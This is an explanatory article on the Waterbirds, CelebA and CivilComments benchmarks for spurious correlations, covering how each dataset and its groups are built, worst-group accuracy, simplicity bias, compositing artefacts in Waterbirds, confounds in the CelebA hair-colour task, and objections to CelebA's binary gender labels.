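# Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments as Benchmarks for Spurious Correlations

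## What these benchmarks test and why they are called intermediate

Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments are datasets that machine-learning researchers use to test what a classifier has learned. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds to be sorted into waterbirds and landbirds. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and the usual task is to tell blond hair from any other colour. CivilComments contains comments on online articles, and the task is to tell toxic comments from the rest. Each dataset has a cue that often accompanies the right answer but does not define it. The cue is the background in Waterbirds, the person's gender in CelebA, and the mention of a group such as women or Muslims in CivilComments. A classifier that has learned the cue instead of the category can still score well on average,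 so detecting the problem requires a special test.

A network trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds may classify a gull in front of a bamboo forest as a landbird, even though gulls are waterbirds. This happens because nearly every bird shown in front of trees in the training data is a landbird.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds to expose this error, and their terms also apply to the other two datasets. The label, $y$, is the answer the classifier must give. The attribute, $a$, is a property that usually accompanies the label, here the background. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. The gull in the forest belongs to the smallest group, waterbirds on land, which contains only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs. A group like this,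 which lacks the usual pairing of label and attribute, is called a minority group. The core feature is the part of the input that defines the label, here the bird itself.

The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a network trained to tell cows from camels. In the training images, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, and the network fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes the idea by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. Among examples with a given label, the core part has the same distribution in training and testing, while the distribution of the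 spurious part changes.

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), does nothing to discourage the use of such a cue. It adjusts the network to minimize the average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong or hesitant answers, over all training examples. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2 percent of the training set, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still be right on almost 99 percent of the training examples.

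### Group shift

The change between training and testing that matters here is a group shift. The groups stay the same and their proportions change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write this as two mixtures of the same ingredients,

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g,$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples inside group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ give each group's share. The test weights can take any values that add up to one. A classifier that can withstand every group shift must therefore cope even with a test that consists entirely of gulls in forests. Since the average loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups, no mixture can be worse than the single worst group. For this reason researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on these benchmarks, the lowest of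 the accuracies computed separately for each group.

The definition doesn't cover many cases. A gull on a city street, for example, is in none of the four groups, and a classifier that passes the test may still misclassify it.

Yang and colleagues also show where the attribute enters a prediction. If the input consists of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$, Bayes' theorem gives

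$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The first factor reflects the evidence from the bird, the middle one any further evidence from the background, and the last one how common the label is. If the bird fully determines the label, as it should in a correctly labelled photograph, then the middle factor is exactly one for the correct label, and the background adds no evidence. A learner that could identify birds perfectly would have no statistical reason to use the background, so if a network does use it, part of the explanation must lie in how networks learn.

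### Simplicity bias

The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent (many small adjustments that each lower the loss) to rely on features that are easier to learn. Researchers had earlier used it to explain why very large networks do well on new data even though they could memorise their training set. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, drew attention to its harms and described an extreme form, in which a network can rely only on the simplest feature and ignore every more complex one, even if all of them predict the label. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. In one experiment they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that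 either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs at random had no effect on their answers, although a network could reach 95.4 percent accuracy from the photographs alone. On purely numerical data, networks also used only the simple feature, even when it was right 95 percent of the time and each complex feature was always right. Shah and colleagues constructed all these datasets for the purpose, and they conjecture that the extreme bias occurs more widely.

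A background can be easier for a network to learn than a bird. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Water and forest typically fill more of the picture than the bird does, and colour alone is partly enough to tell them apart. The bird is smaller, and the network has to recognise it across many species and poses. To isolate the effect of size, Hermann and colleagues drew images with one circle and one square, each with a colour that hinted at the label. As they enlarged the circle, a standard image network relied on it more, and with a large enough circle it did so even when the square was more predictive. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) instead measures simplicity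 by code length, and the colour of a digit can also have a shorter code than its shape.

How often the cue is right matters as well as how easy it is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the two in a toy model. Label and attribute are each $+1$ or $-1$ and agree with probability $\alpha$, and the input is just two numbers, $\beta_c y$ for the core feature and $\beta_s a$ for the cue. The cue dominates when

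$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the average of $y$ times $a$, which is zero if the cue is uninformative and one if it is always right. If training starts from zero, the first step of gradient descent moves the weight on the core feature in proportion to $\beta_c$ and the weight on the cue in proportion to $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1)$, which gives the inequality. The cue needs to be about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature at 95 percent agreement, and five times as strong at 60 percent. The toy model is linear and real networks are not, so these figures illustrate the trade-off rather than predict results on photographs.

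### The worry about planted cues

Simplicity bias harms a classifier through spurious correlations only if the spurious cues are also the simple ones. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that they are, and Arjovsky and colleagues likewise suggest that spurious cues are often easier to detect than the phenomenon of interest. In a test with a planted cue, the designer ensures this by picking a cue that is easy to see, and also decides how often it will agree with the label. A failure on such a test is good evidence that a network will use an easy and reliable cue when there is one, but much weaker evidence about how often natural data contain one. If natural cues are mostly fainter, less reliable, or as hard to learn as the core feature, tests with planted cues exaggerate the harm that simplicity bias does in practice.

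According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), simplicity bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for a model than another's. A test that measures only reliance on a planted cue would miss this harm.

### From painted digits to camera traps

How serious the worry is depends on how the cue got into the data. In the most artificial datasets, researchers add it deliberately. Arjovsky and colleagues gave handwritten digits a binary label, 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, then flipped it at random in a quarter of cases. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the final label 80 percent of the time in one training set, 90 percent in another, and 10 percent in the test set. A classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time, while one that uses only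 colour averages 85 percent in training. Colour is therefore the better predictor in training, and even a learner with no simplicity bias would use it. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird in principle predicts the label perfectly, and the background only imperfectly.

Researchers add the cue to Waterbirds images by cutting real birds out of their photographs and placing them on real scenery. In CelebA and CivilComments, the correlation already exists in the data, so researchers leave the inputs unchanged and select it from among many others by choosing the label and the attribute.

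Natural shifts for which nobody has singled out a cue lie at the far end of the range. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with realistic shifts. In one, a classifier must identify animals in photographs from camera traps not used in training, and in another it must find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Neither is a group shift in the sense above, because the test cameras and the test hospital are new. *WILDS* includes only datasets on which the shift clearly hurt standard models. It leaves out others, such as object recognition for self-driving cars across locations, where a real shift did no appreciable damage. Because the benchmark was meant to collect hard cases, it cannot show how common such cases are.

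Researchers disagree about where the three datasets belong in this range. Koh and colleagues list Waterbirds with the coloured digits as a shift made by synthetic transformation, and include CivilComments among their own natural shifts. Yang and colleagues call all three "real-world". *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) groups CelebA and Waterbirds with the coloured digits because their cues are low-dimensional and shift strongly, and contrasts them with subtler shifts that involve many dimensions. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a 2024 survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues, names Waterbirds and CelebA as tasks in WILDS, although CivilComments is the only one of the three among its ten datasets.

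### What is artificial in each dataset

All three benchmarks can fairly be called "intermediate", but the word refers to something different for each. The difference matters in practice because Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, advise practitioners to choose a method by its performance on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. Judging that similarity requires knowing which part of a benchmark is artificial.

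| Task | Input | Label | Attribute | Source of the data | Source of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Composite photograph of a bird | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Birds from the CUB dataset, scenery from the Places dataset | Set by researchers: 95% of each kind of bird in training has the matching background |
| CelebA | Portrait photograph | Blond or not blond | Male or female | Existing collection of celebrity faces | Present in the collection; researchers chose the pair |
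| CivilComments | Text comment | Toxic or non-toxic | Mention of any of eight identities | Comments on online articles from the Civil Comments platform | Present in the comments; researchers chose the identities |

Waterbirds artificially combines real birds with real landscapes, and researchers choose how often each combination appears. They can therefore make the correlation stronger or weaker, or produce more examples of a rare group for the test set, which is impossible with found data.

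The CelebA benchmark uses the collection's photographs as supplied, and blond men are already scarce in them, appearing in 1,387 of 162,770 training images. The choice to predict hair colour and ignore gender is artificial, since nothing in the collection dictates it. Hermann and colleagues used the same portraits with "attractive" as the label and "smiling" as the attribute. A researcher who wants a striking failure can look for a pair that produces one, but the result then describes that pair better than it describes face photographs in general.

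CivilComments is the closest of the three to natural data. People wrote the comments for their own reasons, and a moderation system would face much the same task. Researchers imposed the groups, which are defined by mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. These groups overlap, unlike the four in Waterbirds. For example, a comment that asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licences belongs to two groups.

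Sources also differ on whether CivilComments tests for a spurious correlation. Koh and colleagues present it that way because toxicity classifiers can learn to treat the mere mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. Yang and colleagues compare datasets by how much information the attribute and label carry about each other. They list spurious correlation as a type of shift in Waterbirds and CelebA but not in CivilComments, where they record only that some identities and one of the two labels are rare. The two views could both be right if the correlation exists but is weak. A low score for an identity group on CivilComments could then come from a shortcut or from having too few examples to learn from.

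## How Waterbirds is made

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds from two existing photograph collections. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph comes with a species name and a mask marking which pixels show the bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location.

### From photograph to composite

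Sagawa and colleagues labeled each bird by its species name, using a list of waterbirds. The list consists of seabirds (gulls, kittiwakes, terns, jaegers, puffins, auklets, pelicans, cormorants, frigatebirds, albatrosses and fulmars) and waterfowl (mallards, gadwalls, mergansers, grebes, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other species counts as a landbird, regardless of where it lives. Kingfishers, for instance, are landbirds in the dataset although they hunt over rivers and ponds. A few species also ended up with the wrong label.

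The mask then works as a stencil. If $x_{\text{bird}}$ is the CUB photograph, $x_{\text{scene}}$ the Places photograph, and $m$ a mask equal to one on the bird and zero elsewhere, the composite is

$$x = m \odot x_{\text{bird}} + (1 - m) \odot x_{\text{scene}},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The bird keeps the position and size it had in the original frame, and the new scenery fills everything around it. Branches, waves and other birds outside the mask disappear.

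Water scenes come from the Places categories ocean and natural lake, and land scenes come from bamboo forest and broadleaf forest. Waterbirds has no separate category for beaches, marshes or riverbanks, where both kinds of bird are common. These categories make the two backgrounds easy to tell apart, although some of the scenes already contain birds.

In the training set, 95 percent of the photographs in each class get the matching background and the rest get the opposite one. Backgrounds are drawn separately for each photograph, so birds of the same species can appear on both. For example, most of the black-footed albatrosses at the top of the dataset's listing on Hugging Face are on water, but a couple are on land.

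### Counts and splits

Chakraborty (2024), in the supplement to a paper on a method called ExMap, gives the size of every group in every part of the dataset:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

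The three totals add up to 11,788, the number of photographs in CUB, so Waterbirds uses each bird photograph once and never shows the same cut-out bird on both water and land.

The 95 percent figure is the share of each class shown on its matching background. Land and water backgrounds are not equally reliable clues to the class, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 98.4 percent show a landbird, while only 85.2 percent of the 1,241 with a water background show a waterbird. A network that relies on the background therefore has a stronger bias toward misclassifying a gull among trees than a sparrow over a lake. Waterbirds on land are also the smaller of the two minority groups.

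Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official split into training and test photographs and set aside a random 20 percent of the training photographs for validation. Researchers use a validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate or when to stop training. In both the validation and test sets, half the birds of each class are on water and half are on land. The test set still has about 3.5 landbirds for every waterbird.

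The researchers could balance the backgrounds this way only because they generated the images. Without balancing, about 64 of the test set's 1,284 waterbirds would be on land, too few to estimate accurately how well a classifier does on them. Balancing raises that number to 642.

Sagawa and colleagues warn that this validation set is not typical. In an ordinary application, an engineer would set aside part of the training data at random, so the validation set would be as skewed as the rest. The researchers expect that this would make tuning for worst-group accuracy harder and noisier. A skewed validation set would contain about 13 waterbirds on land instead of 133, so a single photograph would change the accuracy on that group by almost eight percentage points instead of less than one. Two equally good settings could easily get very different scores. Sagawa and colleagues sensibly balanced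 the set to compare training methods more reliably, but this also gives every method tuned on it better information about the rare groups than a practitioner would usually have.

Balancing the test set creates a further complication, since a plain average over it no longer describes performance on data like the training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute the accuracy of each group separately and weight it by the group's share of the training set,

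$$\text{adjusted average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{4795}\,\text{acc}_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Suppose a classifier gets every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right. Its plain test average is 88.9 percent and its adjusted average is 98.8 percent, while its worst-group accuracy is zero.

### What pasting changes

Pasting a bird onto a new background changes more than the background. *Making Images Real Again* (2021), a survey of methods for combining images, lists the usual faults as an unnatural boundary around the pasted object, lighting that does not match the scene, missing shadows and reflections, differences in resolution, sharpness and noise, and geometric and semantic errors. Waterbirds images can have any of these faults. The size of a bird in the frame depends on how close the original photographer stood, so a tern can look as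 large as a tree. A perching warbler pasted onto the ocean without its branch hangs in the air, and a duck may appear halfway up a bamboo stem.

People notice some of these faults more easily than others. In *Where and Who?* (2017), participants judged whether photographs were real or fake, including some into which a program had pasted people. They also judged versions that showed the pasted figures only as silhouettes. The best-placed silhouettes scored much closer to real images than the fully textured composites did, which indicates that texture and lighting revealed the composites as fake more often than location, size or outline. However, that program was designed to choose plausible places and sizes. The process used to make Waterbirds is not, so its errors of scale and position are probably more noticeable.

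Pasting also changes the statistics of the background. In a real photograph the scenery depends on the species, and not just on whether it is a waterbird. *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025), which uses CUB to test a method that assumes independence between object and background, concedes that the different habitats of birds probably violate the assumption. In Waterbirds the assumption holds within each class:

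$$P(\text{scene} \mid \text{species}, y) = P(\text{scene} \mid y).$$

In Waterbirds, a puffin is as likely as a mallard to appear on a lake instead of the ocean. The background therefore cannot help a classifier tell one waterbird species from another, and it helps predict the label only through whether it shows water or land. Natural backgrounds are more informative and less clear-cut. Reeds, snow or a garden feeder each make some species more likely and others less, and it is often reasonable for a classifier to use them. In the validation and test sets, the background is also independent of whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, which is rarely true in nature.

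### How much pasting matters

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) come closest to a measurement on Waterbirds itself in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*. They trained networks to name the 200 species in real CUB photographs, then tested them on both CUB and Waterbirds. In a second version, they used a separate network to find the bird and blacked out the background in both training and testing. They tried ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), each in three sizes, and always kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a final layer. The table gives the percentage of correct species names.

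| Network | CUB | Waterbirds | CUB, background removed | Waterbirds, background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, small | 86.6 | 55.8 | 84.4 | 77.3 |
| ConvNeXt, base | 88.0 | 66.0 | 85.7 | 80.1 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 88.1 | 66.8 | 87.4 | 82.8 |
| ViT, small | 88.3 | 71.2 | 87.9 | 84.1 |
| ViT, base | 89.2 | 76.7 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| ViT, large | 89.8 | 80.8 | 91.1 | 88.3 |

With backgrounds present, switching from photographs to composites lowers accuracy by 9 to 31 points. When the background is black in both, the drop is only 3 to 7 points. This remaining drop could equally come from damage to the bird's edges or from mistakes by the network that finds the bird. That network's Dice score for the bird, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, fell from 96 percent on CUB photographs to 92 percent on Waterbirds composites.

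Most of the loss thus depends on what surrounds the bird. The experiment cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar scenery from that of the mismatches in light and scale that pasting introduces, because blacking out the background removes both. The size of the loss also varies with training. When Aniraj and colleagues retrained the whole network instead of only the last layer, the base ConvNeXt's accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 66 to 76 percent, while the base ViT's fell from 77 to 68 percent. Naming a species is also harder than the Waterbirds task, in which mistaking one gull species for another does not count as an error.

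*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured the effects of pasting and background separately, using a different dataset. The researchers took nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture of either the same class or a randomly chosen one. The same-class composites have the faults of pasting but keep a helpful background. The standard network ResNet-50, trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes, scored 96.3 percent on the originals, 89.9 percent on same-class composites and 75.6 percent on random ones. Pasting therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and losing the helpful background lowered it by another 14. A ResNet-50 trained on the whole of ImageNet scored 96.2, 82.3 and 76.3 percent, so pasting lowered its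 accuracy by 14 points and losing the helpful background by 6.

These figures don't transfer directly to Waterbirds. Xiao and colleagues cut out their objects with an automatic algorithm, which left rough edges and traces of the old background, while Waterbirds uses masks that people drew. More importantly, researchers both train and test Waterbirds classifiers on composites, and a network trained on composites seems to handle the flaws that pasting introduces. The network that Xiao and colleagues trained on random composites scored 71.5 percent on new composites of that kind and 73.2 percent on untouched photographs.

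Another reason to doubt that these faults explain the failures on minority groups is that all four groups contain them. A gull has a cut edge whether it is pasted onto the sea or into a forest. This argument is weaker for faults that depend on how the bird and background are paired. Gulls and albatrosses are usually photographed under an open sky, so their lighting probably fits an ocean scene better than a bamboo forest. That alone may make waterbirds look less natural on land than on water. Nobody appears to have measured this, or to have repeated the same-class comparison with Waterbirds images. The separate effects of edges, lighting and scale on Waterbirds scores remain unknown.

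One way to limit the problem is to compare composites with composites. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this by replacing the scenery in each Waterbirds image with a scene of the opposite type from the same part of the dataset. The bird, its position, its size and its cut edge stay the same, so any change in a classifier's answer must come from the new scenery or from how well the bird fits into it.

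### Variants from the same script

Sagawa and colleagues published both the finished images and the program that generates them. They caution that rerunning the program does not reproduce their version, because the random choices come out differently. A new run can put different birds into the group of 56 and give every bird a different background. Research groups that generate their own copies therefore work with slightly different benchmarks, even if all the counts agree. They can avoid this by using the released version, which is in a folder named "waterbird_complete95_forest2water2".

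*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) uses only gulls and warblers and draws new random combinations of bird and background for each simulation, so that its results do not depend on a single draw. It also tests each classifier on several test sets that differ in the probability that a bird has the matching background, instead of the standard benchmark's single balanced test set. This shows how accuracy changes as the correlation weakens or reverses.

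The strength of the correlation in training is a setting in the program. *AIM* (2025) uses the usual version, which it calls Waterbirds-95%, and another called Waterbirds-100%. The training set of Waterbirds-100% has no minority groups, so bird and background fit the labels equally well, and nothing in the training data indicates which of them the label is about. Methods that give extra weight to rare groups therefore have no minority examples to weight.

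Bell and colleagues varied the same setting to check a score they devised for how much a spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty. They also made versions with random noise added to the bird or to the scenery, and one with a plain grey background. Noise on the scenery makes the cue harder to use, and noise on the bird makes the core feature harder to use, though the bird's outline stays visible even when noise hides its plumage. They varied the correlation in CelebA too, by selecting among the existing photographs.

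Hermann and colleagues varied how prominent the background was. They trained a small ResNet on images sampled from Waterbirds and tested it on images in which the bird and background matched opposite labels. Accuracy dropped as they made the background a more reliable predictor of the label in training, far more than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background, or made the background greyscale. The difficulty of Waterbirds thus depends partly on how the original photographers, who took the pictures for other purposes, framed the birds.

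Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by running the original Waterbirds program with different backgrounds. The urban backgrounds come from the "street" and "downtown" categories of Places, and the rural ones from its categories for farms and cultivated fields. The birds, the task and the number of images in each group are the same as in Waterbirds, but the new backgrounds have no natural connection with either class. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds to check their own method. They reasoned that two datasets constructed the same way should be equally valid as benchmarks, and the two were similar on their measures.

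## How the CelebA hair-colour task is made

Sagawa and colleagues built the CelebA task from an existing collection of celebrity portraits that came with descriptions of each face, so unlike Waterbirds, it required no new images.

### The collection

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* to train programs that describe faces. They took the photographs from an older set called CelebFaces, and a professional labelling company marked each one for forty yes-or-no attributes. The attributes cover hair and parts of the face (Blond_Hair, Bald, Big_Nose), things the person is wearing (Wearing_Hat, Wearing_Lipstick), and judgements of the whole face (Young, Attractive, Male). The official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. That makes about twenty photographs per person and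 about eight million labels in total.

Professional photographers took the pictures in CelebA, and celebrities dress and style their hair to be photographed. The share of blond women in the dataset therefore does not indicate their share in any wider population.

Liu and colleagues divided the collection by person. They used photographs of the first eight thousand people to train their networks, those of another thousand to train the final classifiers, and those of the last thousand for testing. Sagawa and colleagues kept this official split, so nobody in the test photographs appears in the training photographs, and a network cannot classify a test photograph correctly by having memorised that person's hair colour.

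### Choosing the pair

Sagawa and colleagues made Blond_Hair the label and Male the attribute. Their only intervention was to choose this pair, but they had many to choose from, because CelebA's forty attributes allow 1,560 ordered pairs. They chose gender because classifiers can learn spurious associations between a label and demographic information, and they published a script that lets others choose a different attribute. Most later studies have kept the original pair.

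Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the four training counts. Chakraborty's supplement to *ExMap* (2024) gives the same four and adds those for validation and testing:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| Not-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
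| Not-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

In the training set 14.9 percent of the photographs show blond hair. The figure is 24.2 percent for women and 2.0 percent for men. What this tells a classifier is easiest to see in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{blond} \mid a)}{P(\text{not blond} \mid a)} = \frac{P(\text{blond})}{P(\text{not blond})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid \text{blond})}{P(a \mid \text{not blond})}.$$

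The last factor is about 0.12 for men and 1.8 for women, so learning that the person is a man divides the odds of blond hair by more than eight, while learning that the person is a woman slightly less than doubles them. Even among women, "not blond" is still the more likely answer, so gender can decide an uncertain case but never justifies the answer "blond" by itself. A network that relies on gender is most likely to err by classifying blond men as not blond.

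The label and attribute are also much less correlated in CelebA than in Waterbirds. The absolute correlation coefficient, computed from the training counts, is 0.31 in CelebA and 0.87 in Waterbirds.

CelebA has only one rare group, blond men, whereas Waterbirds has two. Men make up 5.7 percent of the blond class, close to the 5 percent of mismatched backgrounds in Waterbirds, but the not-blond class is split almost evenly between women and men. *Just Train Twice* (2021) counts not-blond women as a minority group because they break the supposed pairing of women with blond hair, although they are the largest group. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) mistakenly gives blond women's share of the data as 44 percent, which is the share of not-blond women. *HSFM* (2026) deals with the imbalance by drawing a smaller version, CelebA\*, that has two minority groups. Scores on that version are not comparable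 with scores on the original.

The CelebA test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, while the Waterbirds test set has 642 of waterbirds on land. CelebA has about twenty photographs per person, so those 180 probably show far fewer than 180 men.

### What the four groups leave out

Sagawa and colleagues call the second class "dark", but it contains everything that the labelling company did not mark as blond: black, brown and grey hair, bald heads, and hair hidden under a hat. Across the whole collection, *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) counts 14,176 photographs of someone bald or wearing a hat among the 172,616 not-blond ones (8.2 percent), and 166 among the 29,983 blond ones (about half a percent). A bald head is good evidence for "not blond", but a hat may only hide the colour.

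Blond hair is also more often wavy, in 46 percent of the blond photographs compared with 29 percent of the others. *Decompose-and-Compose* adds that short hair is more often not blond, a judgement made by eye because CelebA has no attribute for length. *DDB* (2025) treats length and waviness as spurious features in their own right, and balances the training data with generated pictures of people with short, straight blond hair.

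Hair length matters for reading the results. In Waterbirds, scenery and species are independent within each class, so waterbirds on land are no harder to recognise than those on water, apart from the effects of pasting. The counterpart for CelebA would be

$$P(\text{hair} \mid \text{gender}, y) = P(\text{hair} \mid y),$$

and this is almost certainly false. Blond men usually have shorter hair than blond women, which leaves fewer blond pixels in the picture. A network that ignored gender completely could still do worse on blond men, simply because it has less hair to judge by.

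Gender in CelebA is correlated with many other visible attributes. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, computed the correlations among 39 of the attributes, all except Attractive. Male has a correlation of −0.79 with Wearing_Lipstick and −0.67 with Heavy_Makeup, both far stronger than its correlation with blond hair. They then grouped attributes that tend to occur together. Blond hair fell into a cluster with lipstick, makeup, earrings, wavy hair and youth, while Male fell into another with beards, neckties, baldness and grey hair. Gender is therefore also correlated with age, and baldness and grey hair, two of the ways a person can be "not blond", are more typical of the men in the collection.

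This makes it harder to say how simple the cue is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls gender arguably the most complex of the spurious features it compares, because a network has to examine and weigh many facial traits, no one of which need be decisive. Hair colour, by contrast, is a colour spread over a large part of the picture. The usual explanation based on simplicity bias therefore fits Waterbirds much better than it fits this task. A network might still use one of the simpler traits associated with gender, such as red lips, without learning to recognise gender itself.

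Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, looked for such hidden cues by comparing where networks look. For each photograph they made a heatmap of the regions that most affected the answer about one attribute, and a second heatmap for Male. If $\hat{M}_1$ and $\hat{M}_2$ are the two maps, each scaled to sum to one, their overlap score is

$$\frac{\langle \hat{M}_1, \hat{M}_2 \rangle}{\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{M}_1 + \hat{M}_2) \right\rVert^2},$$

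where the numerator multiplies the maps pixel by pixel and adds up the results. The score is one for identical maps and zero for maps with nothing in common. Blond hair scored 0.72 and wavy hair 0.65, although the networks' answers for the two were about equally correlated with their answers for Male. Serianni and colleagues then retrained the networks on subsets in which they varied the correlation with Male from −0.5 to −0.1. The overlap for wavy hair shrank as the correlation weakened, while the overlap for blond hair stayed where it was.

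They take this as a sign that some unlabelled property connects blond hair with gender, and warn that methods which rebalance the labelled groups might struggle as a result. But the heatmaps for blond and wavy hair differed mainly around the eyes and nose, a region that includes the eyebrows. Heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not which features within them. Since eyebrow colour often matches hair colour, the network could be using it as a legitimate cue for blond hair.

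Rebalancing can have side effects. In the CelebA experiments of *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024), balancing the data changed how strongly the label correlated with other attributes, most of all black hair, and the trained models still encoded gender. *Out of Spuriousity* adds beardlessness, youth, makeup, lipstick and pale skin to the list of possible spurious cues. But each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and with only 1,387 blond men, some groups soon have few or no examples.

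### Training with the wrong groups

A method that relies on the named groups might fail if they describe the correlations only roughly. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a network to minimize the loss on the group where it is highest, instead of the average loss. Group DRO requires a group label for every training photograph.

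They withheld the Male attribute and supplied Wearing_Lipstick in its place. They also added four distractors, which they did not regard as spurious cues: Eyeglasses, Smiling, Double_Chin and Oval_Face. The five attributes and the label each have two values, which gives $2^6 = 64$ groups. Group DRO minimized the loss on the worst of these 64 groups, but they scored the trained network on the four original groups. They trained all the networks in the comparison with a strong penalty on large weights, which kept them from fitting the training set perfectly.

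| Training method | Groups known in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 4, from hair colour and Male | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | 64, from hair colour, lipstick and four distractors | 78.9% |
| ERM | None | 37.8% |

The imperfect groups preserved 41 of the 49 points that group DRO gains over ERM, which is encouraging for anyone who can identify a cue only approximately. But lipstick is an unusually good stand-in, since Serianni and colleagues found it more strongly correlated with Male than any other attribute in CelebA. Nearly all blond men must therefore fall into the groups of blond people without lipstick, where group DRO can give them extra weight without using the Male label. With a less closely correlated attribute, more of the extra weight would go to photographs of other people.

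The experiment changed both the substitute and the distractors, so it cannot show which caused the eight-point shortfall. The distractors could easily account for some of it, since they divide blond people without lipstick into sixteen groups, some of them presumably tiny. A method that always focuses on the worst group may then end up fitting a few unusual photographs.

The lipstick experiment and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) together suggest that a rough group label for every photograph can be more useful than an exact label for a few, though their set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. In the 2022 paper, group DRO reached 80 percent on blond men when it had every group label. With only some of the labels, it did about as well as ERM, which scored 45 percent. A variant designed for incomplete labels recovered nine of the lost points.

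### The objection to using CelebA

Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using CelebA for benchmarking altogether, even though it passes all three of the validity tests they propose. They object to its gender labels, which an outside annotator assigned by looking at each face and choosing between two genders. They argue that treating these labels as facts about the people pictured reinforces a view of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

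Researchers who still use CelebA mostly acknowledge the problems with its Male label. Serianni and colleagues note that the label forces people's presentation into a binary and that nobody knows what standard its creators applied. They use it anyway because they want to develop and test measures of bias, and existing work on such measures uses it. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* also acknowledges that a binary gender label can be harmful and that self-reported gender would be preferable.

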